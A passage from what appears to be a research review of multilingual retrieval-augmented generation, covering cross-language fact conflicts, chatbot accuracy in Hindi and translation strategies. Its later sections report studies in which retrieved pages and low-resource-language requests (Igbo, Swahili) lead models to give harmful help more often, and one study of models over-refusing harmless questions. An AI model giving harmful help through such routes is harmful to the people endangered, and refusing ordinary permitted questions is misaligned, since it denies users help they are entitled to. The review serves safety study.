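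Ki and colleagues tested whether document length, document order, embedding similarity, pre-training or the topic being local explained the preference, and none did. Fine-tuning shrank Llama's gap from 63.0 points to 1.5. That is surprisingly good, since the model was given only the two articles to work out which fact was true. It may have learned to recognize the style of the altered sentences, which would not help with mistakes made by people.

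### When no document matches the question's language

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, used invented facts so that models could not answer from stored knowledge. Their 170 documents, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, describe a festival on a made-up planet and a war between two branches of a family. Models received two sets of documents that were in different languages and partly disagreed. On average, 42% of answers drew on the documents in the question's language, 29.6% on those in the other language and 8.6% on both, while the rest matched neither.

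As in *Where's Waldo?*, the preference for the question's language was strongest when the documents gave contradictory facts. Answers then followed the document in the question's language 35.4% of the time and the foreign-language document 12.1% of the time. When only one document contained the fact, that document's language made almost no difference (41.5% and 39.9%).

Sharma and colleagues also looked at cases where neither document is in the question's language, which are common for Swahili speakers. The models used English documents most, at 49.3%, followed by German (44.5%), Chinese (42.1%), Hindi (40.8%) and Arabic (39.8%). This order broadly follows the amount of text in each language and agrees with the preference for English that Wu and colleagues found. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models favour English documents in their citations even when other documents are more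 relevant.

Sharma and colleagues did not test any very low-resource language, and they name Swahili as an example of what is missing.

### Disputed territories

Documents in different languages sometimes disagree about questions that have no agreed answer. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, asked models which country 251 disputed territories belong to. One is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. Their dataset, BordIRLines, has 720 questions in 49 languages and supplies ten Wikipedia passages with each question. The questions come from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), which covers each territory in the languages of its claimants, an average of 2.11, so answers about a territory can be compared across only a few languages.

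Li and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer in different languages. Command-R, a model trained for RAG, scored 64.2 without documents, 74.3 with passages in the question's language and 78.7 with passages in several relevant languages. For GPT-4o-mini, however, passages in the question's language lowered the score from 78.6 to 71.7. If each user gets only documents in their own language, retrieval can therefore make a model's answers less consistent across languages.

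Passages in several languages also reduced geopolitical bias, the tendency to name a different owner depending on the language of the question. On the researchers' scale, Command-R's bias fell from 28.7 to 12.2 with passages in the question's language, and to 5.9 with passages in several languages. Operators therefore have some reason to search in several languages on contested topics, even though the models may then favour one language.

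The share of citations that went to each language varied much more for questions in low-resource languages than for questions in high-resource ones. This may mean that models are less predictable for these users, but it doesn't show that their answers are less accurate. Li and colleagues compared answers with a reference source only in English. A system that gave every user the English Wikipedia's position on each territory would score perfectly on consistency but would still be wrong about some of them.

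### Misled more often, or only swayed?

These experiments show that language affects which document a model chooses, often strongly, but not that a false document misleads speakers of low-resource languages more often than other people. CLEAR comes closest to testing this, and its PopQA results show nearly the same loss in Swahili as in English. Its StrategyQA results suggest a larger loss in Swahili once the two erratic models are excluded, and are the best evidence here for compounding.

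Bengali is the only low-resource language with a controlled comparison of how models answer when two documents disagree. The models followed the document in the question's language about as strongly for Bengali as for Japanese or Korean. A better test would put a true statement in a Swahili article and a conflicting false one in an English article, then swap the statements, and report the wrong answers to Swahili questions separately.

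A model with no preference between languages could still do more harm in languages whose documents are wrong more often, as they may be in a small Wikipedia with few editors. None of these studies measured how often the documents in each language are wrong.

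## Whether the errors come from finding documents or from reading them

In most experiments so far, researchers chose which documents the model received. A chatbot user gets an answer based on whatever the search engine returns, so a wrong answer in Hindi or Swahili may come from a poor search, poor reading of good documents, or both. Poor search would fit the view that noisy documents do equal harm across languages, while poor reading would fit the view that they do more harm in low-resource ones.

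### Six chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top articles from six BBC services, and a language model turned them into 25 questions per service, for a total of 2,100. Local journalists write for these services, so the Hindi articles are not translations of English ones. The questions were in the language of the article, had five options, and were about details such as a figure, a name or a date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

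| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
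| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The other four languages averaged within 2.4 points of English, so using a language other than English did not in itself lower scores much. Gemini 3 Flash, the best chatbot, scored 6.6 points lower in Hindi than in English, while GPT-4o mini scored 19.7 points lower. But Gemini 3 Flash's errors roughly tripled from English to Hindi, while GPT-4o mini's less than doubled.

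Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The chatbot had found nothing useful in 38.8% of them, and in 32.7% it had relied on a related source that gave different details. About 19% involved errors in reading or reasoning after the search, but only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. The rest of that 19% came from overriding the evidence (8.2%), attaching a fact to the wrong person or place (4.5%), confusing dates, and dropping qualifiers. The remaining wrong answers were badly formatted replies.

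These shares are approximate, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors and the line between search and reading is not always clear. One French question asked how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner, administered in Florida from 1813. The BBC article gave 2.02 hectares. Grok 4's reply mentioned a grant of 5 acres, the same area, but then chose a further grant of 350 acres. This looks more like a reading error, because Grok 4 had found the right fact but picked another, though Suzgun and colleagues present it as a case of English sources displacing French ones.

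### A sound document that leads to a wrong answer

One Hindi question asked what percentage of the world's working merchant seafarers are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping sources gave 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10%.

Both figures could be right, because the sources may cover different years or count different groups of seafarers. The English source still acts as noise for this question, since it leads the model away from the expected answer. It is very hard to reject because it is relevant, clearly written and probably accurate. Better Hindi would therefore not have helped GPT-5 much unless it had also found the Hindi article and noticed the disagreement. Calling ten percent an error is a little harsh, because the question did not mention the Hindi article.

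A similar mismatch affected an Arabic question about floods in the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. The BBC Arabic article reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000 and chose 10,000. A careful reader would have searched again after seeing that 50,000 was not one of the options.

### Why Hindi did worse

Suzgun and colleagues also ran the chatbots without web search. The chatbots answered 51% to 61% of the English questions correctly and close to 60% of the Hindi ones, so they seem to have understood the Hindi questions and to have had about as much background knowledge for them. But search added 31 points to GPT-5's score in English and only 15 in Hindi. This does not fully rule out a reading problem, since a model that read Hindi pages badly would also gain less from them.

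Grok's citations are more direct evidence of a search problem. It cited the BBC 2.1 times a day for questions from the Hindi service, compared with 7.9 to 9.2 times a day for questions from each of the other five services. Grok seems to have seldom found the article that a Hindi question came from.

The researchers suspect that English sources are displacing Hindi ones. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for the leading Russian outlet, and the chatbots still scored 89.9%. Reliance on English sources therefore can't explain the Hindi gap by itself. It may lower accuracy more in Hindi because many of the failed questions concerned village incidents and local administration, which the English-language press seldom covers.

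Mismatched sources caused a similar share of errors in both languages, 38.5% in Hindi and 39.5% in French. Because Hindi had more errors overall, mismatched sources caused errors in about 8 of every 100 answers in Hindi and 4 in French. This difference accounts for less than 4 of the nearly 10 percentage points between the two languages' error rates.

Some of the gap may come from the test itself. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on these in every language. Hindi still scored lower when the researchers compared only education stories. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have ranked English pages higher in the search results. The BBC also restricts automated copying of its pages, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. The multiple-choice format raised all the scores, which fell by 16 to 17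 points on average in a one-day trial without answer options. Researchers disagree on whether Hindi is a low-resource language, so the result may not apply to Swahili or Amharic.

Search is a weak point in English too. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a pilot with 50 English questions and three models. The models did better when given every article with the evidence, plus 20 distractors, than when given up to 100 passages from a search of 609 articles. The two conditions drew on different pools of documents, so the pilot shows how much the whole search step lowers performance rather than how well models read.

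### When the right document is already there

Wu and colleagues removed most of the search problem by giving each model passages from the right document, in the language of the question. They used 197 Wikipedia documents in eight languages, replacing the names with invented ones and moving the dates to between 2124 and 2200 so that models could not answer from memory. The score was the share of the expected answer's three-character sequences that also appeared in the reply, which gives some credit when a name is spelled differently.

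GPT-3.5 scored 72.8 in English and 32.7 in Arabic, which Wu and colleagues treat as relatively low-resource. Because the model was given the right document, the 40-point gap is strong evidence that it read or wrote Arabic badly. But three other models scored higher in Arabic than they did on average across the eight languages. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, scored 79.2 in Arabic and averaged 78.5. For Arabic, the general claim that models extract answers less well in low-resource languages therefore depends heavily on GPT-3.5's result.

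The test still included a small search step, because a retriever picked the five most relevant pieces of each document. The retriever could have left out the piece with the answer more often in Arabic, but this is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's failure, because Qwen2-7B did well with what were presumably the same pieces.

A system can also find and understand the right passage but fail to answer in the language of the question. When the document and the question were in different languages, GPT-3.5 scored 48.6 if an answer in any language counted, but 15.0 if it had to be in the language of the question. Asking the model to give the answer as it appeared in the document and then translate it raised these scores to 59.1 and 19.6.

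### Whether newer models have closed the reading gap

Wu and colleagues report that larger models vary less between languages. Aya-23's spread between languages fell from 12.5 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 4.8 in the 35-billion-parameter one. But Qwen2's spread, which was already small, rose slightly from 3.6 to 4.3 in a model ten times larger.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that kept the retrieved passages fixed and asked the questions in Arabic, German, Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese. The scores ranged only from 62.5 to 63.7, so the language of the question made almost no difference. If most of those passages were in English, as the questions' origins suggest, this result shows that models understand Thai questions but gives little evidence of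 how they read Thai documents.

For languages with very little text, the gap remains. Thoresen and Smart found many more unsupported answers in Icelandic than in English, even when models had the right article. *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension* (2026) tests three models on legal passages in Tulu, a language of India's south-west coast with about two million speakers. The models answered between 41.7% and 48.3% of the 60 questions correctly when Tulu was written in the Kannada script and they had no retrieval or other help. These scores are better than chance but far below what a legal adviser would need.

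With the same retrieval set-up, all three models did substantially better when the question was an English gloss than when it was in Tulu. But an English question can lead the retriever to better passages, so the difference could come from search as well as understanding. Only Llama 3 scored lower with retrieval than in its best condition without it.

Newer models seem to read languages such as Arabic much better than GPT-3.5 did, but they still have trouble with Icelandic and Tulu. Compounding is therefore most plausible in the languages that researchers test least.

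### Which languages the ranking favours

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied rerankers with questions in 13 languages. For each question, a retriever fetched 50 passages from Wikipedias in all 13 languages, and a reranker picked five. Well over half of the passages that one widely used reranker picked were in English or the language of the question.

This can rank the passage with the answer too low to be read. For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the top five passages were all in the question's language, and none of them helped. The passage with the answer was in another language and ranked tenth.

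To estimate how much such choices lower scores, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language, had the model answer once from each language's best passages, and kept the highest-scoring answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the average score from 48.9 to 63.6. Arabic gained 20.9 points and English 9.2, so languages for which the ranking works poorly might have more to gain.

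But keeping the best of several attempts raises scores even when the language of the passages makes no difference. If a model had a 40% chance of answering correctly from any one language's passages, the best of three independent attempts would be right 78% of the time. Some of the 15-point difference must therefore be luck. The researchers also infer that useful evidence is spread over many languages. But when several languages tied for the best answer, the researchers divided the credit equally among them, which may make the evidence look more evenly spread than it is.

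Retraining the rerankers to prefer passages that led to good answers raised scores by only 1 to 2 points. Either rerankers are hard to correct or the language bias lowers scores much less than estimated.

Park and colleagues question whether the preference for English is a bias. Both teams used MKQA, whose questions began as English-language Google searches. The recorded source page was in the English Wikipedia for 73% of the queries, and in each of six other editions for at most 1.4%. A search engine that favours English for these questions may therefore just be favouring the pages that contain the answers. Results could be quite different for questions first asked in Thai.

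Those percentages probably understate what the other Wikipedias contain, because the records were built from English pages and the same fact can appear on a different page. Searching in the local language may therefore still be worthwhile when the recorded page is missing from that language's Wikipedia.

Park and colleagues then tried to calculate how much language preference remains after allowing for factors such as the size of each collection, the location of the source pages and the share of each language among the top 50 results. Most of the preference for English disappeared, and a preference for the language of the question took its place. This correction may remove a real bias along with the distortions, because the share of English among the top results is nearly what the original preference score measures (their correlation is above 0.99).

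### When the text itself is the obstacle

A search can also fail because of how the collection was prepared. In *Retrieval or Representation?*, Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) re-examined VisR-Bench, the benchmark where retrieval was less accurate in languages such as Arabic and Finnish. Its documents are long PDF files with tables and figures, and software must convert these files to text before a keyword search can use them.

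Changing only the text recognition and the treatment of words, while keeping the same keyword search (BM25), raised the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five results by up to 8.9 points, averaged over 15 languages. Most of the improvement came from better text recognition in Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese, and from reducing inflected words to a common form in Czech, Slovenian and Croatian.

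That second remedy should also help with Swahili. *Anasoma* ("she reads"), *walisoma* ("they read", past tense) and *atasoma* ("she will read") share the stem *soma*, but BM25 treats them as three unrelated words. A simple tool that strips the prefixes would let a question containing any one of these forms match all three.

For each language, Asenov and colleagues chose the set-up that scored best on the benchmark itself, so their gains are probably somewhat larger than an operator could expect. Few if any of the 15 languages are truly low-resource. Still, replacing the scanning software shrank the gap, so the gap cannot have come entirely from the retriever or the model that reads its results.

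### Translating the documents

If search finds passages in many languages and the model reads English best, an obvious remedy is to translate the passages into English before giving them to the model. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* introduces CrossRAG, which does this and still replies in the user's language. The comparison is done in steps, so it gives a rough idea of how much low-resource languages lose in search and how much in reading. The table shows the gain in points at each step for high-resource (H) and low-resource (L) languages.

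| Step | GPT-4o, H | GPT-4o, L | Command-R, H | Command-R, L | Llama-3-8B, H | Llama-3-8B, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search all languages, not only the user's own | 3.6 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Then translate the passages into English | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Wider search and translation both helped low-resource languages more than other languages, and wider search helped them more than translation did. This suggests that finding documents was the larger problem but that reading them was a problem too. The split is only approximate, because translation introduces errors of its own, which hide part of the reading problem, and also spares the model from handling several languages at once.

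One question in Korean was who made the song "Barbie Girl". The search returned two English passages, one of which named the band Aqua, and three Korean passages, mostly about Barbie films. Llama-3-8B answered that Mozart had composed the songs with modern pop producers. Given translations of the same five passages, it answered Aqua. GPT-4o answered correctly without translation.

With CrossRAG, most of the baseline gap between high-resource and low-resource languages remained. On MKQA, scored by matching three-character sequences, GPT-4o reached 66.6 in the high-resource languages and 47.9 in the low-resource ones, about the same difference as before translation.

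Translating the question instead of the documents requires less translation, but one mistake can ruin the whole search. For example, one Spanish question was who wrote variations on *Campanita del lugar*, the Spanish name for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" (the answer is Mozart). Google Translate turned the title into "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned irrelevant pages about Peter Pan and "Jingle Bells". A mistake in translating a document usually spoils only one passage.

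Translating the documents can also introduce errors. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their Arabic documents, questions and answers into English, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 79.2 to 42.5. They suspect that mistranslated names caused the drop. Invented names are especially hard because a translator may spell the same name differently in the document and in the expected answer. A better translator does help, as CrossRAG's scores rose by 1.3 to 3.5 points when GPT-4o replaced Google Translate.

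For newer models, the benefit is doubtful. Park and colleagues tested three models from 2025 with CrossRAG and with the same kind of search without translation. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Model | Questions in English | Average of seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +5.1 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |

None of the three models gained clearly more on questions with passages to translate than on English questions, for which the passages should already have been almost entirely in English. DeepSeek's gain was large, but its scores on English questions rose too. Something other than translation, perhaps the prompt, must have raised those English scores, and it may have raised the others as well.

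In the same tests, translating only the question beat CrossRAG with every model, the opposite of the earlier result. With Qwen3-235B, the Thai score rose from 40.7 to 60.5. Some of this gain may come from scoring. A model given an English question may reply in English, and English names match an English answer key more often than Thai transliterations match a Thai one. Park and colleagues did better still by combining the translated question with the original and the local names of people and places, which could prevent a mistake like the Tinkerbell one.

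An operator using a recent model in a well-covered language may therefore gain little from translating documents. Translation could help more in a language like Tulu, which models still read poorly, but translation software has also been trained on little Tulu text.

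## Whether retrieval leads to more harmful help in low-resource languages

A bad document can also lead a model to help with something it would otherwise refuse, such as writing malware or harassing someone. Most of the evidence is in English, where even harmless documents can have this effect on some models.

### How retrieval weakens refusals in English

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. An automated judge labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe replies rose markedly for eight of the models. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them.

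Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this rise. Of the sets of five paragraphs, 5.3% contained a harmful answer, and with the remaining sets Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time. Sometimes a model used harmless information in a harmful way. For example, one model received a document on how to counter climate change denial and wrote a misleading speech promoting that denial. In other cases, a model added harmful details it had learned in training, although it was told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training has less influence when a model has sources to summarize, because the training covers direct questions but not summarizing sources.

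Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval because it was bad at answering from documents. It gave unsafe replies 3.4% of the time without documents and 2.2% of the time with safe documents. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions with the answers in the documents, it got only 42.5% right and declined to answer 22.2%. No other model declined more than 4.7%.

An and colleagues used a search engine to choose the documents. They also counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed that it was, so some of the "safe" ones may have contained harmful details. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly. They tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, so a higher score means a less safe model.

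| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Documents that contained the answer made every model much more likely to give it. Documents on the same topic had a weaker and less consistent effect. When three automated judges rated the replies for harm, these documents clearly raised the rate of harmful replies only for Qwen, with a slight increase for Phi. Every model gave the fewest harmful replies with random documents, so longer input alone does not explain the loss of safety.

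But many of the harmless replies given with random documents were abstentions. When Phi was asked how to cause fatal car accidents and had no documents, it declined on safety grounds. When it had articles about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. Both replies are harmless, but the second does not show that Phi identified the request as dangerous.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used real web pages, sorted by whether they opposed or enabled a harmful act. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help). Eight open models averaged 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with off-topic pages, 2.25 with pages that opposed the act and 2.91 with pages that enabled it. Even pages that opposed the act therefore made the replies more harmful on average. The harmful details were often missing from the page, so the models must have learned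 them in training.

The researchers report that the opposing pages raised scores by 25%, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. The increase was 0.45 points, mostly from the four Qwen models, whose scores rose by an average of 0.70. The other four models' scores rose by an average of 0.20, and one of them, Gemma-3-12B, showed no increase. This largely agrees with *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where Qwen was also the exception and the increase was less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model.

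The timing of the retrieval also mattered. Replies averaged 2.66 when a model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, but 2.44 when it had already fetched the page for a harmless one. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has started acting on it. If so, a model that opens pages more readily in Igbo than in English would be less likely to refuse harmful requests in Igbo, even before it reads the pages.

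### Refusing harmless questions

Harmful text among the documents can also make a model refuse a harmless question, which is called over-refusal. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) mixed harmful and harmless passages in sets of three, five or seven. One example paired a question about how doctors assess chest pain with two useful passages and one about a fake medical certificate.

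Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased. Its refusals were most common in chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

Some of these refusals may have been abstentions, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and a set of only harmful passages may not have contained the answer. The automated judge had to label every reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, with no category for missing information.

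Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's rate to 4.3% by shifting its internal activations towards those it had when answering harmless questions. They chose the settings using part of the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. They did not compare languages. A model that refuses whenever it sees dangerous text would score well on harmful requests in any language, but be of little use to someone whose searches often return such text.

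### Whether the model opens the page

In their multilingual study, Nawal and colleagues examined separately whether a model opens the page linked in a harmful request and whether it then gives harmful help. They tested 296 requests, each with a page that directly enables the harmful act, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. They class the last four as lower-resource because each has about a billion tokens or fewer in mC4, a large web collection, compared with 24 billion for Hindi.

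In the first experiment, they translated only the request and left the page in English. The table divides the ten models into four small open ones (3 to 14 billion parameters), two mid-sized open ones (27 and 31 billion) and four closed ones (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1). All figures are percentages.

| Step and models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
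|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page, small open | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
| Opened the page, mid-sized open | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Opened the page, closed | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 |
| Harmful answer after opening, small open | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Harmful answer after opening, mid-sized open | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Harmful answer after opening, closed | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

The closed models opened pages only slightly more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, but much more often in the lower-resource languages. Once they had opened a page, they gave harmful answers more often in every other language group than in English, and slightly more often in Chinese and Hindi than in the lower-resource languages. The particular disadvantage of low-resource languages therefore comes from how often the models opened pages.

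When the request was a harmless one to summarize the page, the closed models opened it about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, so a general habit of opening links in Igbo does not explain the difference. The signal-detection measure d′, applied earlier to abstention, also measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when deciding whether to open a page. From English to Igbo, d′ falls from about 2.0 to 1.1 for the closed models and from 1.6 to 0.1 for the small open models. In Igbo, the small open models therefore opened pages almost equally often for harmful and harmless requests.

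The rise also persisted under several checks. In Igbo, the average rate across all ten models was 27.5 points higher than in English, and it was still 23.3 points higher when Nawal and colleagues kept only the 202 requests that three automated judges rated as well translated. Translating the system's instructions into the user's language made the closed models open pages even more often, by 6 to 12 points.

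Of the 296 requests, 80 are for copyrighted text. These are less dangerous than the others, and models usually accepted them even in English. For the other 216, the closed models opened 24.9% of pages in English and 60.2% in the lower-resource languages. For requests about chemical and biological harm, the average for all ten models rose from 27.9% in English to about 53% in the lower-resource languages.

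Nawal and colleagues also removed the link and asked the closed models to consult the web, which is closer to how people use a chat assistant. The models tried to open a page for 14.9% of the harmful requests in English, 42.6% in Swahili and 57.9% in Igbo. The experiment stopped at the attempt, so it didn't measure how often a search would lead to harmful help.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that even without retrieval, models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, while still answering harmless ones. A request's harmfulness can still be detected in the model's internal activations, but it often doesn't trigger a refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produce less than 10% of the refusal signal seen in English,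 in most combinations of language and model. This could explain why closed models that understand most Swahili requests still open the page.

### From an opened page to a harmful result

A model that opens more pages but answers them less harmfully could be safer or less safe overall. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate:

Harmful results = share of requests for which the model opens the page × share of harmful answers among those requests

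Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21.3% of English requests and gave harmful answers to 44.4% of those, or about 9% of all English requests. In Igbo, the rates were 77.4% and 79.9%, or about 62% of all requests. The table gives this overall estimate for each of the ten models, in percent.

| Model | English | Igbo | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31 | 43 | 53 |
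| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 11 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 26 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 62 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 37 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 61 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 62 | 46 |

Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, gave harmful answers less often in Swahili (10.8%) than in English (about 26%), even though it opened nearly every page in Swahili (98.0%). These figures are rough because the model often produced no final answer after opening a page, leaving only 80 answers to score in English and 93 in Swahili. If all the missing answers count as harmless, the rate is still lower in Swahili (about 3%) than in English (about 11%). The model is also unusual for its size. Among the replies that could be scored, the four small models together gave harmful results more often in Swahili (45.8%) than in English (32.3%).

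The product leaves out harmful answers that a model gives without opening the page. These made up only 2.0% of all replies given without opening the page, but 24.5% of Gemma-4-31B's such replies in Igbo. Including them raises Gemma-4-31B's total to about 28% in English and 42% in Igbo, so the apparent tie between the two languages in the table is misleading.

Part of the rise in harmful answers after a model opens a page could come from a change in the mix of requests, since models open more pages when asked in Igbo. Nawal and colleagues therefore also looked only at requests for which each model had opened the page when asked in English. Among these, the closed models' share of harmful answers was 45.2% in English, 73.5% in Chinese, 77.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Igbo. The English page was the same for every language, so most of the difference came from the language of the request.

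Translating the request into English before the model decides whether to open the page removed much of the extra harm. The closed models' average rate of harmful results fell from 55.3% to 29.5% for Igbo requests and from 36.6% to 22.7% for Swahili ones, compared with 17.7% for requests made in English. An operator could add this step cheaply, but it may work less well for real users. The test requests had been translated from English, so they were probably easier to translate back than a question that a Swahili speaker had phrased from scratch.

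### Refusal or failure to understand

To test whether the models understood the translated requests, Nawal and colleagues separately asked them for a one-sentence summary in English. The four small models understood 99.2% of the requests in English, 44.0% in Swahili and 10.0% in Igbo. The closed models understood 90.8% in Swahili and 73.5% in Igbo.

An automated audit then sorted the harmless answers by cause. The next table adds the harmful answers, so each row covers all answers given after a model opened the page. A failed answer is too general, incoherent or based on a misunderstanding of the request. The last column covers answers that the main judge rated harmless but the audit rated at least partly harmful.

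| Models and request language | Harmful | Refused | Failed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open, English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Small open, lower-resource | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Mid-sized open, English | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Mid-sized open, lower-resource | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Closed, English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Closed, lower-resource | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

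The small models gave fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages entirely because more of their answers failed. They did not refuse more often. The closed models failed only slightly more often than in English and refused much less often.

Results for individual requests support the same conclusion. Excluding copyright requests, when the small models had understood the request, their share of harmful answers was about the same in the lower-resource languages as in English (71.0% versus 67.9%). When they had not understood it, the share was lower than in English (53.7% versus 63.8%). The comprehension test and the answers came from separate runs, so this association doesn't prove that misunderstanding prevented harm.

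A model can give a harmful answer to a request it does not understand, probably because it draws on the linked English page. Small models answered about 71% of Igbo and Swahili requests in English, and a model that recognizes little more than the link can still summarize the dangerous text on the page. Its harm rate then reflects the page's content more than what the user wanted.

Low comprehension is therefore poor protection against harmful answers, and that protection may not last as a model's Swahili improves. The closed models are already worse off in Igbo, where they understand enough to help with harmful requests but refuse less reliably than in English. This fits the suggestion that compounding is strongest in languages a model handles only passably. Across the closed models and all seven languages, weaker comprehension tended to go with more harmful answers, but the correlation was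 weak enough to be due to chance.

The audit's labels are uncertain because no person checked them, and because a general answer with no usable details, which the audit counts as a failure, can be a deliberate way of withholding help. In a related experiment in which small models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, 79.2% of their harmless answers were labelled as failures or complaints about the language. The figure falls to 62.5% if general answers are not counted as failures, so most of the harmless answers were not refusals under either count.

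### The language of the page and of the answer

Models may not refuse a harmful request in Igbo because they have had little safety training in that language. If the same problem applied to retrieved documents, a dangerous page should do more harm in Igbo than in English. Nawal and colleagues tested this by keeping the request in English and translating only the page.

The page's language made little difference. Across Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili pages, harmful answers fell by an average of 3.1 points for the closed models and 0.9 points for the small ones. The largest change for the closed models was a fall of 6.8 points with Igbo pages. The two mid-sized models ran with different limits on page and answer length, so their results are not directly comparable.

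This is evidence against the idea that models overlook danger in documents written in low-resource languages. However, part of the fall came from the models' difficulty with the language. With translated pages, 9.0% of the closed models' answers cited such difficulty, and their share of refusals dropped from 49.1% to 43.2%. The models may also have had less need to recognize danger in the page because the English request already made the harmful purpose clear.

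In a third experiment, the request stayed in English and the page was in another language, but the models were told either to answer in English or to answer in the language of the page. The table covers only requests for which a model opened the page under both instructions.

| Models | Page language | Harmful, answer in English | Harmful, answer in page language | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
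| Closed | Chinese and Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% | +12.3 |
| Closed | Igbo and Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% | +1.4 |
| Mid-sized open | Chinese and Hindi | 53.8% | 66.3% | +12.5 |
| Mid-sized open | Igbo and Swahili | 60.0% | 59.2% | −0.8 |
| Small open | Chinese and Hindi | 81.4% | 79.6% | −1.8 |
| Small open | Igbo and Swahili | 78.6% | 65.4% | −13.3 |

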